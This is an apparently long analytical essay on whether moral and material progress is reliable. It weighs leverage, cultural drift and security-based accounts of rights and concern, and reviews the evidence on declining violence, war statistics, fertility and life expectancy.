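Children cannot strike, rebel or vote, yet they gained a great deal. In 1870, 40 per cent of British ten-year-olds were enrolled in school, and by 1900 all of them were. Parliament made elementary schooling free in 1891 and later raised the leaving age to twelve. If people gain rights because they have leverage, it is not obvious why children made these gains.

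One answer is that children benefited from their parents' votes. The big expansion of British schooling came after the reforms of 1867 and 1884 gave many working men the vote. Another is that states and employers wanted educated workers and capable soldiers, and children would become one or the other within a few years. France supports this second answer, since primary enrolment there rose from 51 to 68 per cent under the Second Empire, before the country had a working democracy. Both answers seem right, but they apply less well to children who would never be able to work or fight, and whose parents were too few to swing an election. Good care for those children would be better evidence of sympathy than schooling is.

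Votes for women are harder to explain by leverage, and Acemoglu and Robinson do not try to fit them into their model. They accept that British women won the vote mostly because social values changed. The suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they never threatened a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson add that votes for women did little to redistribute money from rich to poor, so the elite had less to lose. France badly needed women's work in the First World War but still made them wait until 1945 to vote, which weakens the argument that wartime work gave women leverage. Abolition may be a stronger counterexample, if slave-owning societies gave up large profits to free people they could have kept exploiting.

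Another objection is that societies had stopped serving most people long before AI. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that they claimed only a rough fit between societies and what people want. A voter who loses most policy arguments may still have decent roads and schools, because the state needs a productive population to tax. That reply is fair, but it makes the protection that comes from dependence less valuable. American governments needed their citizens' work and taxes throughout those years and could still disregard them on many questions. Dependence seems to secure a minimum, and people have to organise to get more.

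### If leverage fell

On this view, groups should win rights soon after rulers come to need them or after they learn to act together, and people with no leverage should gain mainly through others who have some. Gains should stall where rulers find a substitute for their own people, such as foreign troops or oil revenue. Existing gains may last for a while, because a right written into law and defended by political parties is hard to remove. But Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that nobody can take back the vote is too strong. France disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after it adopted universal male suffrage, and Italy, Germany, Austria, Spain and Portugal all abandoned democracy between the world wars. Those governments still needed workers and soldiers, so dependence was not enough to save democracy.

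A group that lost its leverage but kept its rights for generations would be strong evidence against the view. Retired people come fairly close. They no longer work and will not fight, yet many countries pay them generous pensions. But they still vote, and the workers who fund their pensions expect to grow old themselves. People whose work and military service AI had replaced would also have the vote, but they would not have the support of younger workers whom the state still needed.

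## The view that moral change is drift or favourable circumstance

The choice view and the dependence view both give reasons to expect culture to serve people. Two other accounts are much less reassuring. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that natural selection among cultures used to keep customs adapted to survival, which is not the same as welfare, but has largely stopped doing so. Buchanan and Powell think moral concern widens when people feel safe and shrinks when they feel threatened. If either account is right, the last few centuries are a poor guide to the next few.

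### How a culture stays on the road

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving a car. The road is the range of customs that let a group survive and reproduce, and it bends as technology and trade change. Culture tends to stay on the road if there are many different cultures, if bad customs bring heavy losses, if the environment changes slowly, and if cultures change little on their own. With a hundred thousand cultures, a few will usually already have customs that suit the new conditions, and they can grow and replace the rest, whereas a single culture that leaves the road has no others to replace it.

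Hanson thinks all four conditions held in 1700. In an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he describes a world of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people living around a village. War, famine and disease struck often, so a village that adopted a harmful marriage custom could lose out to its neighbours. The world's population took about a thousand years to double, and each generation tried to live as its parents had.

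Then governments turned peasants into nations, often by force, and over the last century the elites of those nations came to share one culture. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and war and famine now rarely destroy a whole culture. Customs also change faster, because since about 1900 many educated people have tried to reform their culture instead of preserving it. Hanson attributes much of this to youth movements, which grew once high schools and colleges kept young people together. He doubts that these movements pay much attention to whether a custom will help a society last.

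Hanson thinks all this reform is dangerous because cultures have merged and life has become safe. When there were thousands of villages, each changed a little in its own direction, and neighbours replaced the ones that went badly wrong. When a single worldwide culture changes and its mistakes go unpunished, they add up. Hanson adds in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that modern people follow abstract values more and particular rituals less, and that abstract values are harder to copy accurately because each person has to guess them from how others behave. These errors might cancel out if they were independent, but people often learn from the same films, songs and famous events.

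The argument applies only to customs that people cannot easily change on their own. An employee can try a new way of taking notes but cannot ignore the company's rules on paperwork, so only competition between companies tests those rules. Hanson thinks technology and business practice are still evolving well, but he worries about shared norms, such as those on marriage and children.

Hanson argues by analogy that selection between whole cultures matters a great deal. He says that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rivers, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones. When the interviewer asked how large the effect was in nature, he could not give a figure. He also says that neighbours "quickly" replaced peasant cultures that went wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the New Guinea estimates, in which a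 single custom takes centuries to spread this way. That may have been fast enough in a world that changed over a thousand years, but it means that selection between cultures never guided them very well.

### Falling fertility

Hanson's main evidence that culture has drifted off course is the fall in births. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman in rich countries and about 2.2 worldwide, where more children die young. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?* gives a world average of almost 5 in 1950 and 2.2 now. The United Nations' baseline estimate for 2026 is 2.23. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put it at 2.19 at most, after adjusting for newer birth statistics, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility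 rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they expect the world's population to peak in 2056, three decades before the peak the UN projects.

Of the twenty largest economies, only Saudi Arabia has a fertility rate clearly above replacement, according to the UN estimates for 2026 collected in MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026). India's rate is 1.93 births per woman, the United States' 1.62, Japan's 1.23, China's 1.03 and South Korea's 0.76. At South Korea's rate, a hundred people would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) notes that fertility tends to stay low once it has dropped below replacement, especially to 1.5 or less, and that government incentives raise it only slightly.

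Women in poor countries still have more children, and the average in Africa is 4.1 per woman, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*. But fertility has fallen in both rich and poor countries for sixty years, and the St. Louis Fed's *Declining Fertility Rates across the World* (2026) finds that the gap between the richest and poorest has narrowed from three children to less than one. Hanson would expect this pattern if everyone were copying the same elite, but it would also arise if parents everywhere preferred smaller families once they could control births and count on their children surviving.

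Hanson predicts that small, insular groups with many children will inherit the world. The Amish, a traditionalist Christian community in North America, have doubled every twenty years for over a century and now number about 400,000. The Haredim, strictly observant Jews, are growing as fast. Hanson says Christians took over the Roman Empire by doubling at this rate for three centuries. He speaks of the Amish coming to dominate in "another couple centuries". At this rate, however, there would be only about 410 million Amish after 200 years, and they would need almost 290 years to reach eight billion.

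Their children would also have to stay Amish. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after the interview, the interviewer points out that by some counts a tenth of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans, who were also insular and had large families. Few of those Americans live like Puritans. Hanson himself expects the Amish and Haredim to grow rich, merge into a new world culture and start drifting too.

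### Adaptive for whom?

Hanson judges a culture by whether it lasts and multiplies, so a norm he counts as failing may serve living people very well. By that measure the villages of 1700 did well, largely because hunger and war removed the ones that didn't. He mentions that greatly reviving poverty, war and disease might help, though "at obviously severe costs", which would end progress as measured by welfare.

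Hanson uses "drift" for any movement away from what is adaptive, so the term covers both random and predictable change. A random walk in values would help people only by luck. But Hanson also expects some predictable changes, as people whom selection once pushed into farming habits go back to living more like foragers. These changes include more travel, leisure and democracy, and less war, dominance and work. Cofnas describes almost the same changes and interprets them as people finally getting what they had always wanted. The predictable part of Hanson's drift is therefore better evidence for the choice view than against it.

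Hanson answers people who don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive by saying that "maladaptive lineages go away." Anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants does need to have some, but that gives no reason to have more children to someone who wants a good life and wishes the same for others. Hanson also treats a culture too much like a family. A culture can recruit other people's children, and the low-fertility culture of the world's elites has been extremely good at this. It would run short of recruits only if nearly everyone joined, or if the groups that held out learned to keep their young people from leaving.

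The answer does count against the claim that progress will last. If the societies that treat people best keep shrinking while others that treat them worse keep growing, a culture can serve people well for centuries and still be replaced. Hanson fears for open inquiry, democracy and equality between the sexes. But *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, objects that when a fertile culture replaces a dying one, selection is working as it should. Hanson fears losing things that he and his culture value, and one can fear that without any theory of adaptation.

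Hanson also expects living people to suffer. In standard economic growth models, fewer people produce fewer new ideas, so he thinks innovation will slow to a halt as population falls. Charles Jones, whose paper he relies on, writes that its results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd thinks universities and laboratories have made innovation depend much less on population size, and says he would worry more if there were only 100,000 people left. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts that it will arrive in the next 50 to 100 years, a view that now looks far too pessimistic.

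Hanson also suspects that rising mental illness and drug addiction are signs of drift. They would be much better evidence than small families that culture is failing people, because they hurt the people who have them and a small family may not. But *Our Big Oops* only calls this suspicion "believable" and gives no figures.

### Morality as a response to safety

Buchanan and Powell think exclusive morality, which reserves full moral concern for one's own group, works in much the same way as the armour of some water fleas. These fleas grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water while they are developing. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is worth having only where there are predators. Exclusive morality similarly tends to develop where people grow up with signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as infectious disease, fierce competition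 for food, or attack. Without those signs, people can develop an inclusive morality that extends to strangers and even to animals. Since moralities can be more or less inclusive, Buchanan and Powell suggest thinking of a dial instead of a switch.

A flexible response to strangers would have helped early humans because strangers were sometimes raiders and sometimes trading partners, allies or spouses. But trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a friendly one only meant a missed opportunity. People therefore tend to see threats that aren't there, and leaders can exploit this. Nazi propaganda, for example, described Jews as germs and rats. Buchanan and Powell recount that a teachers' manual of the time recommended the Golden Rule, but only toward "racial comrades".

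Safety makes inclusion possible but does not guarantee it. Inclusion also requires literacy, markets that give people reasons to cooperate with strangers, and what Buchanan and Powell call open-ended normativity. This is the ability to examine and revise the norms one lives by, even when doing so makes one less likely to survive and reproduce.

Buchanan and Powell emphasise this capacity because they doubt that cultural evolution can explain inclusive morality. Severely disabled people and laboratory animals can neither repay help nor punish neglect, so a group gains no obvious advantage by protecting them. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggests that wider concern has become prudent because the poor and oppressed can increasingly retaliate. Buchanan and Powell reply that the excluded bear most of the harm of exclusion, which is also a problem for the view that groups gain rights when they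 gain leverage. Copying the majority or prestigious people can spread a norm that is already common, but it cannot explain how an inclusive norm first became common.

Brownstein and Kelly think this dismissal is too quick. Theories of cultural evolution already allow for people inventing new norms deliberately, through reasoning and other means, and selection then acts on the results. The capacity to invent norms this way also needs explaining. The philosopher Allan Gibbard points out in his review that people can revise their norms for the worse, so one still has to explain why scrutiny so often led to wider concern. He thinks the question "How would you feel if it were done to you?" must be part of the answer, but nobody yet knows why it moves people in some conditions and not in others.

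### Does threat narrow moral concern?

There is a fair amount of evidence that security and prosperity affect moral attitudes. Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that ethnocentrism and xenophobia are stronger in societies with more infectious disease. Hostility to minorities tends to rise in severe economic downturns, and outbreaks such as Ebola lead people far from the danger to favour harsh treatment of foreigners. The timing of reform is also consistent with this, since large movements against slavery and cruelty to animals appeared roughly when productivity took off in Britain and western Europe.

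Much of this evidence is correlational, and disease, poverty and weak government often occur together. In an experiment that Buchanan and Powell cite, one person proposed how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and both got nothing if the stranger refused. People from societies with well-developed markets proposed much fairer splits. This supports Buchanan and Powell's claim that moral responses depend on circumstances, but it shows the effect of trade more than of safety.

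The flea is also an imperfect model, because it grows armour in response to what it detected early in life, whereas panic about an epidemic changes adults' attitudes within weeks. Buchanan and Powell admit that nobody knows how signs of threat produce the moral response. Some history also fits the theory badly. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, in the middle of a long war with France. In the American South, a culture of honour that suited herders in lawless country outlived those conditions by generations. Buchanan and Powell attribute such delays to cultural inertia, and hostility in safe countries to false beliefs about danger. Both explanations are plausible, but together they let the theory accommodate almost any outcome.

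Even if threat produces hostility, its absence may not produce much concern for outsiders. Buchanan and Powell accept that favouring one's own group is harder to change than hating others. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu build on this in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, arguing that people whose altruism is basically parochial could not become fully inclusive. The theory better explains why safe people stop attacking strangers than why they would make sacrifices for them.

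Buchanan and Powell conclude that the recent movement toward inclusion is "not inevitable or perhaps even probable", because it needs so much cultural and institutional support. People take past gains for granted and may not notice when that support fails. Still, their theory implies a stronger tendency toward inclusion than that conclusion suggests. Safety encourages inclusion, and inclusion helps people build the institutions that keep them safe. The process can also reverse, with fear leading to conflict and conflict to more fear.

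### Where the two accounts differ

Hanson, like Buchanan and Powell, thinks favourable conditions made liberal values possible and expects those values to suffer if the conditions end. The two accounts differ on what happens while the conditions last. If Buchanan and Powell are right, safe societies that have little contact with one another should tend to widen their moral concern independently. Random drift would not produce that pattern, although Hanson's return to forager habits might. The processes in the two accounts also work at different speeds, since a frightened public can turn on outsiders within a few years, whereas differences in fertility take centuries to change a civilisation.

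The Amish are a useful test case. They have lived for generations in a rich and mostly peaceful country, so on Buchanan and Powell's account their moral concern should have widened, unless inertia or a belief that the outside world is dangerous prevented it. Hanson's projection depends on the Amish staying insular and continuing to have large families as they prosper. But they can be insular without being hostile to outsiders, and Hanson himself describes them as good people who help their neighbours. Testing this would mean finding out whether the Amish now think they owe more to outsiders than their great-grandparents did.

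## Whether violence has declined

Pinker's case for progress depends on a long fall in violence, and Buchanan and Powell's theory requires that life has become safer for many people. The evidence is fairly good for murder in Europe but much patchier for societies without states. Modern records of war are decent, but very large wars are so rare that statisticians still disagree about what the records show.

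### Murder in Europe

Historians estimate medieval homicide rates by counting the killings in the coroners' rolls or court registers of a town or county and dividing by an estimate of its population. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected many of these estimates and combined them with the national statistics that begin in the nineteenth century. The rates fall steeply after the late Middle Ages, sooner in England than in Italy. Pinker puts the drop between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century at 10-fold to 50-fold, according to Scientific American's *Steven Pinker*.

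Historical murder rates can be wrong because either the number of killings or the size of the population is wrong. Suppose a town's records show two killings in a year. If 5,000 people lived there, the murder rate was 40 per 100,000. If 8,000 did, it was 25, or 12.5 if one of the deaths was an accident. Historians raise such problems in *The Darker Angels of Our Nature*, a collection of essays against Pinker. According to Lancaster (2024) in *Review of The Darker Angels of Our Nature*, Dag Lindström objects that the surviving evidence comes disproportionately from towns, and Sara Butler objects that medieval names for crimes varied. Better medicine can also lower the murder rate without any fall in violence, since someone might now survive a stab wound that would have been fatal in 1400.

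These problems make the size of the fall uncertain, but they probably did not create it. The fall appears in many places with different kinds of records, and much of it came before surgeons could do much about stab wounds. We can therefore be confident that murder declined in western Europe. But the series leaves out killing by governments. In the same collection, Philip Dwyer and Elizabeth Roberts-Pedersen criticise Pinker for stressing that one-on-one homicide declined during the Nazi era while playing down the Second World War and the Holocaust.

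### Killing in societies without states

For earlier periods and smaller societies, researchers rely on skeletons and anthropologists' reports. According to Turchin, the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley compared both with modern figures and found that the chance of dying in war was about ten times higher in societies without states than in the twentieth century. Pinker uses similar evidence and credits the move from foraging to farming with a fivefold fall in violent death.

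Estimates of past violence depend heavily on which sites and groups are sampled. In a hypothetical village of 200 people, six die of ordinary causes each year and one raid in fifty years kills 20. Violence accounts for 20 of the 320 deaths over the fifty years, or about 6 per cent. But if archaeologists find everyone who died in the raid and only a third of the ordinary graves, the figure is 17 per cent. In *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, Oka, Kissel and colleagues warn against measuring past violence from such single episodes (quoted in New Savanna 2018). Linda Fibiger argues in *The Darker Angels* that Pinker distorts the skeletal evidence. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* cites several researchers who question how Pinker grouped deaths from very different periods and areas.

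Samples may also count murders together with war deaths. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* describes a review of 21 small societies in which violence within communities accounted for 56 per cent of the deaths and violence between communities for 38 per cent. Combining the two makes little difference to whether life appears dangerous, but it matters a good deal when judging whether the danger came from war.

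Small groups are also more likely to have extreme rates by chance. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who wrote *Only the Dead* (2019), illustrated this to 80,000 Hours with American deaths from poisoning. The worst counties have far higher rates than the worst states, although every county is in a state, because a few deaths change the rate much more in a small population. A list of small societies will likewise include some with very high rates of violence. Critics also ask why Pinker left out peaceful societies such as the Hopi.

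Stateless societies could also be violent. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* describes endemic violence lasting several millennia in small societies with no central government. The anthropologist Douglas Fry, a critic of Pinker, agrees that violence has declined over the 5,000 years or so since the first states, but he thinks it rose during the previous 5,000 years, after farming began. Turchin agrees and compares the rise and fall to the shape of the Greek letter Λ. If they are right, comparisons that start with late stateless societies begin near the peak of violence.

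The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt argue that small societies have higher rates of war deaths because they are more vulnerable, not because they are more violent. They compared 24 hunter-gatherer and other stateless groups with the countries that fought in the world wars. Larger populations lost a smaller share of their people to war but more people in total. Ten deaths in a raid would wipe out a tenth of a band of 100 but a tiny share of a country of millions. Oka and colleagues add that larger societies send a smaller proportion of their people to fight.

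Pinker calls Falk and Hildebolt's analysis "mindless curve-fitting". He says the Soviet Union lost more people than India in the Second World War because Hitler invaded it, and that population size had little to do with it. His objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the general relationship between population size and war deaths.

Even if Falk and Hildebolt are right, vulnerability to violence still affects how well people's lives go. Someone who moves from a band where one person in ten dies violently to a state where one in a thousand does is safer, even if the new neighbours are no gentler. Their argument weakens the claim that people became morally better much more than the claim that they became better off. Braumoeller agrees with Pinker that states reduce the risk of violent death, but rejects how Pinker compares the figures. That seems right. Many stateless societies were probably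 much more dangerous than modern states, but the evidence is too poor to support "ten times" as an average.

### Why a long peace proves so little

The "long peace" is the period since 1945 in which the leading powers have mostly avoided fighting one another. It is hard to interpret without understanding heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few enormous cases dwarf all the others. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed such a distribution but still averaged 1.7 metres. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who met them one at a time could go for years without seeing a giant.

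Clauset uses the Correlates of War list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Three-quarters of them killed fewer than 26,625 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Among the larger wars, the chance that a war kills at least x people in battle is roughly proportional to x^−0.53, so wars that reach ten times a given death toll are only about 3.4 times as rare as wars that reach that toll.

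Clauset estimates that a war as big as the Second World War comes once in 161 years on average. Call it 160. In any given year the chance of avoiding one is 159 in 160, so the chance of avoiding one for 80 years is

(159/160)^80 ≈ 0.61.

If nothing had changed after 1945, the chance of getting through the next 80 years without another such war would thus have been 61 per cent. If the danger had fallen by half, to one such war in 320 years, the chance would have been 78 per cent. Eighty years without such a war therefore do very little to show whether the danger halved or stayed the same.

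People have mistaken a long peace for a decline in war before. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes the nineteenth-century historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who thought that "for a very long period wars have been becoming less frequent". His country had just had nearly forty years of peace.

### The tests

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least five million came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years, so sixty years without one is no evidence of a decline. Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years.

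Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, object that Cirillo and Taleb refused to let other researchers examine their data. They also think the test could easily have missed a recent change. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 500 times, then flips a coin that lands heads only 30 per cent of the time 65 times. All 565 flips together would still look much like those of a fair coin. Pinker and Spagat had made a similar reply earlier, arguing that one has to compare the periods before and after the Second World War directly.

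Clauset calls a war large if it belongs to the deadliest quarter, and counts ten large wars from 1914 to 1939 and five from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated alternative histories in which every war kept its date but got a size drawn at random from the historical list. In 62 per cent of them, there was a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one from 1940 to 2003. He calculates that the pattern would have to last about another century to become statistically significant. He does not rule out a change in the underlying risk, but thinks any change cannot have been dramatic.

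Braumoeller considers how often conflicts start as well as how large they become. He divides the number of conflicts by the number of pairs of states that could realistically have fought. At first he counted every use of force between states. Pinker objected that this included cases with no real chance of escalation, such as a warship firing missiles at a country that cannot respond. Braumoeller accepted the point and counted only cases in which the other side fought back.

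Braumoeller found no long-run decline in the rate at which conflicts begin. Outside the world wars, the typical rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). The early figures mostly cover Europe, so the increase may not be real. He also found no change in how readily wars escalate.

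Pinker and Braumoeller also calculate very different odds for the long peace. Pinker uses the frequency of great-power wars between 1495 and 1945 to put the chance of only one such war in the next 65 years at one in a thousand. Braumoeller puts the chance of seventy years of peace at 24 per cent. He explains that he counts only general wars, which draw in most of the great powers, and assumes a 2 per cent chance of one starting each year, while Pinker counts smaller wars too. Both calculations may be right. Great powers seem to have fought less since 1945, but that is weak evidence that another general war has become unlikely.

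In a review of Braumoeller's book, Spagat objects that Braumoeller attacks a position Pinker does not hold. Pinker describes a jagged, reversible decline, mostly since 1945, rather than a steady one over centuries. Spagat also notes that Braumoeller fails to find a difference between war sizes before and after the Second World War and then treats them as identical. Clauset's result has the same problem. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the record would look just as it does if wars with more than five million deaths had become almost impossible after 1945.

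Spagat and van Weezel can reject the hypothesis of no change only if they divide deaths by world population, move the break from 1945 to 1950 and include civil wars. There is a good reason for each choice. But Braumoeller criticizes studies that try many dates and kinds of war until they find a significant result, and their study is somewhat open to that criticism.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, use a program to find when the pattern of war sizes changed, instead of choosing a date themselves. The program puts the wars in date order and tries many ways of dividing them into periods. It scores a division higher when the periods have different patterns of war sizes, but subtracts a penalty for each extra cut so that it doesn't find changes everywhere. The researchers tested the method on invented data, ran it with two kinds of penalty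 and put most trust in the cuts that appeared with both. They used the Correlates of War data, including civil and colonial wars, and a second list by Kristian Gleditsch. The clearest changes came around 1910 and 1950, with others around the 1830s and 1994.

This is the best evidence that something changed after the Second World War, but it shows the start of a violent period as well as its end. War may have become less deadly after 1950 partly because it had become so much deadlier after 1910, which would be a return toward normal rather than a decline over centuries. *Pi-Change* (2026) also supports the long peace, but its method started with 1914 and 1939 as likely dates for a change, so its support is weaker than it looks. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to date the change by combining battle deaths with counts of anti-war language. It assumes that both reflect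 the same underlying process, so it cannot show that moral change made war less deadly.

### Deaths per head and total deaths

Whether war has declined depends on the measure. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) finds no convincing evidence that total battle deaths declined between 1816 and 2007, but he finds a likely decline in battle deaths per head of world population from 1947 onward. "Likely" here means a probability of at least 66 per cent.

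World population is now about three and a half times what it was during the Second World War, so if wars had killed the same number of people every year since then, the death rate would still have fallen by about 70 per cent. Clauset objects that dividing by world population makes sense only if violence grows in proportion to it, and that doubling Canada's population would not make a war in Yemen deadlier. Cirillo and Taleb quote another critic, Robert Epstein, who asks why anyone should be content with a merely relative decrease.

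Deaths per head is the better measure for welfare because it gives the average person's risk, although that risk varies widely by place. A war in Sudan hardly endangers anyone in China. But a falling rate is poor evidence that culture became more peaceful, because population growth alone can lower it. Battle deaths can also fall because better medical care saves more wounded soldiers, which improves welfare but doesn't mean that there is less war. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that Pinker overlooked this improvement in military medicine.

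The average person's risk of dying in battle was almost certainly lower in the decades after 1950 than between 1910 and 1950. It is much less clear whether the risk was lower than in the quieter parts of the nineteenth century, because van Weezel compares the later period with everything since 1816, including the world wars. Nobody knows whether the chance of another huge war has fallen.

### The record to 2025

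In July 2020, Reiter noted in *Only the Dead and the Future of War* that there had been no war between states since 2003, except arguably the one between Russia and Ukraine. He thought the world had not gone so long without one since before Napoleon. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

The figures published in June 2026 are much worse. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023, including fighting between Iran and Israel and between India and Pakistan. The record is less alarming than it sounds, because a conflict needs only 25 battle deaths to count and there are more states now than in 1946. But thirteen conflicts passed 1,000 battle deaths in 2025, the most since 1992.

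About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses Uppsala's data but gives a total of more than 255,000. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people. Armed groups and governments deliberately killed about 76,500 civilians (one-sided violence), more than five times as many as in 2024. Most of the increase came from Sudan, especially the massacres after a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher.

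The table compares 2025 with the world wars, using Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates for the wars and a world population of 8.2 billion for 2025.

| Period | Deaths | World population | Deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 15.4 million | 1.78 billion | about 200 |
| Second World War | 73 million | 2.31 billion | about 530 |
| 2025 | 244,600 | 8.2 billion | about 3 |

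The comparison is rough, because historians' totals for the world wars may include deaths from hunger and disease. The gap is narrower if only battle deaths are counted, at about 120 per 100,000 people a year in the Second World War and about 2 in 2025. 2025 was one of the worst years since the Cold War, but the average person's risk was still far lower than in the early 1940s. One bad year does not show that the trend has ended, but it is a reason to be less confident that the drop after the Cold War will last.

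If Cofnas's account is right, we should expect stronger evidence of a decline in murder than in war. Courts and police can give people who want safety some protection from their neighbours, but no comparable authority can make states keep a truce. However, rulers also had their own reasons to suppress murder, since they lost tax revenue when their subjects were killed, so the fall in murder fits the dependence view about as well.

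## Whether people came to live longer, richer and happier lives

Even in the most violent societies, most people died of causes other than violence, usually an infection, and many died as small children. Ending every murder and war would usually have added only a few years to the average life, whereas the decline of infectious disease added decades. Longer life is the best-documented part of the case for progress. There is much less evidence on poverty before 1900, and nobody asked large samples of people how happy they were until the 1940s.

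### Longer lives

Life expectancy at birth is the average age people would reach if they faced the death rates of a given year throughout their lives. It is easy to misread. Suppose 40 per cent of children die at an average age of 2, and everyone else lives to 55 on average. Life expectancy is then

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 55 = 33.8 years,

but hardly anyone dies at 34. If the share who die as children falls to 20 per cent, life expectancy rises to 44.4, although no adult lives any longer.

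For a long time life expectancy hardly changed. English parish registers suggest that it stayed between about 30 and 40 for three centuries after 1541. The historian James Riley put the world average at under 30 in 1800 and a little over 30 in 1900. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) estimates that life expectancy worldwide rose from 51.2 years for women and 47.9 for men in 1950 to 76.3 and 71.5 in 2023, or about 74 overall. Adults gained as well as children. A 65-year-old American could expect to live about 14 more years in 1950 and nearly 20 in 2019.

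The gains reached every region, though unequally. Life expectancy ranges from 62 years in sub-Saharan Africa to 83 in rich regions, according to Fletcher (2025), *Global Life Expectancy Sees Post-COVID Rebound*. Sub-Saharan Africans today live about twice as long as the average person did in 1800.

The COVID-19 pandemic cut global life expectancy by about two years, and by 2023 it had returned to its 2019 level. But without the pandemic, it would probably have kept rising. *Temporary shock or lasting scar?* (Dowd, Schöley and colleagues, 2026) extended the trends from before 2020 in 34 rich countries and found that life expectancy in 31 of them was still below the expected level in 2024. After earlier disasters, countries usually returned to their previous trend quickly.

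Some of the recent setbacks were unrelated to the virus. Between 2011 and 2023 the death rate among people in their thirties rose by half in the United States and Canada. Fletcher attributes the rise mainly to suicide, drug overdoses and heavy drinking. The overdoses are a problem for the view that people keep the customs that serve them, since most of those who died were not forced to start taking drugs.

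Longer lives also include more years of illness. Garmany and Terzic (2024), in *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps*, calculated that the average number of years a person spends in poor health rose from 8.5 in 2000 to 9.6 in 2019. Life expectancy rose by about six and a half years over the same period, so most of the added time was healthy. Mental health may be an exception to the improvement. Fletcher reports that anxiety disorders increased by 63 per cent and depression by 26 per cent between 2010 and 2023, though some of the increase may reflect more diagnosis.

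### What lengthened them

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston estimated that between 75 and 90 per cent of the worldwide gain in life expectancy from the 1930s to the 1960s came from something other than countries' own rising incomes. He plotted countries' life expectancy against their income at different dates. People in richer countries lived longer at every date, but a country in the 1960s had a much longer life expectancy than a country with the same real income in the 1930s.

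Around the same time, the physician Thomas McKeown argued that better nutrition had caused most of the decline in mortality in Britain, because deaths from many infections fell long before doctors could treat them. That timing is evidence against medicine as the main cause, but it doesn't favor nutrition over sanitation, and later researchers put much more weight on clean water.

American cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, so economists can compare changes in death rates in cities that had just done so with changes elsewhere. David Cutler and Grant Miller used this method in 2005 and credited clean water with 43 per cent of the fall in deaths in their sample of cities in the early twentieth century. In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) found a much smaller effect. Filtration was associated with 11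 to 12 per cent lower infant mortality, and chlorination, sewage treatment and rules on bacteria in milk seemed to make no difference.

Part of the disagreement came from copying errors. Anderson and colleagues found mistakes in 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths in the earlier study, and correcting them cut the estimated effect of filtration on infants by two-thirds. In a comment, Cutler and Miller (2022) corrected the data and accepted a smaller effect on infants, but still credited clean water with 38 per cent of the overall decline. Anderson and colleagues suspect that nutrition and living conditions caused most of the rest of the decline, but call this "an educated guess".

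Evidence from other countries falls in between. Gallardo-Albarrán and Moatsos (2024), in *Development and inequality*, summarise comparable studies in which infant mortality fell by roughly 10 to 30 per cent after cities built waterworks and sewers. In industrial cities, piped water did little without sewers. Infant deaths fell by much more than 30 per cent overall, so clean water was one large cause among several.

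Vaccination also helped people live longer. Edward Jenner introduced it against smallpox in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Shattock and colleagues estimated in 2024 that over fifty years vaccines had prevented 154 million deaths and accounted for 40 per cent of the worldwide fall in infant mortality. These estimates are less certain than a count of deaths because they rely on models of what would have happened without vaccines. But vaccines clearly contributed far more to the recent gains in poor countries than to Britain's gains before 1900.

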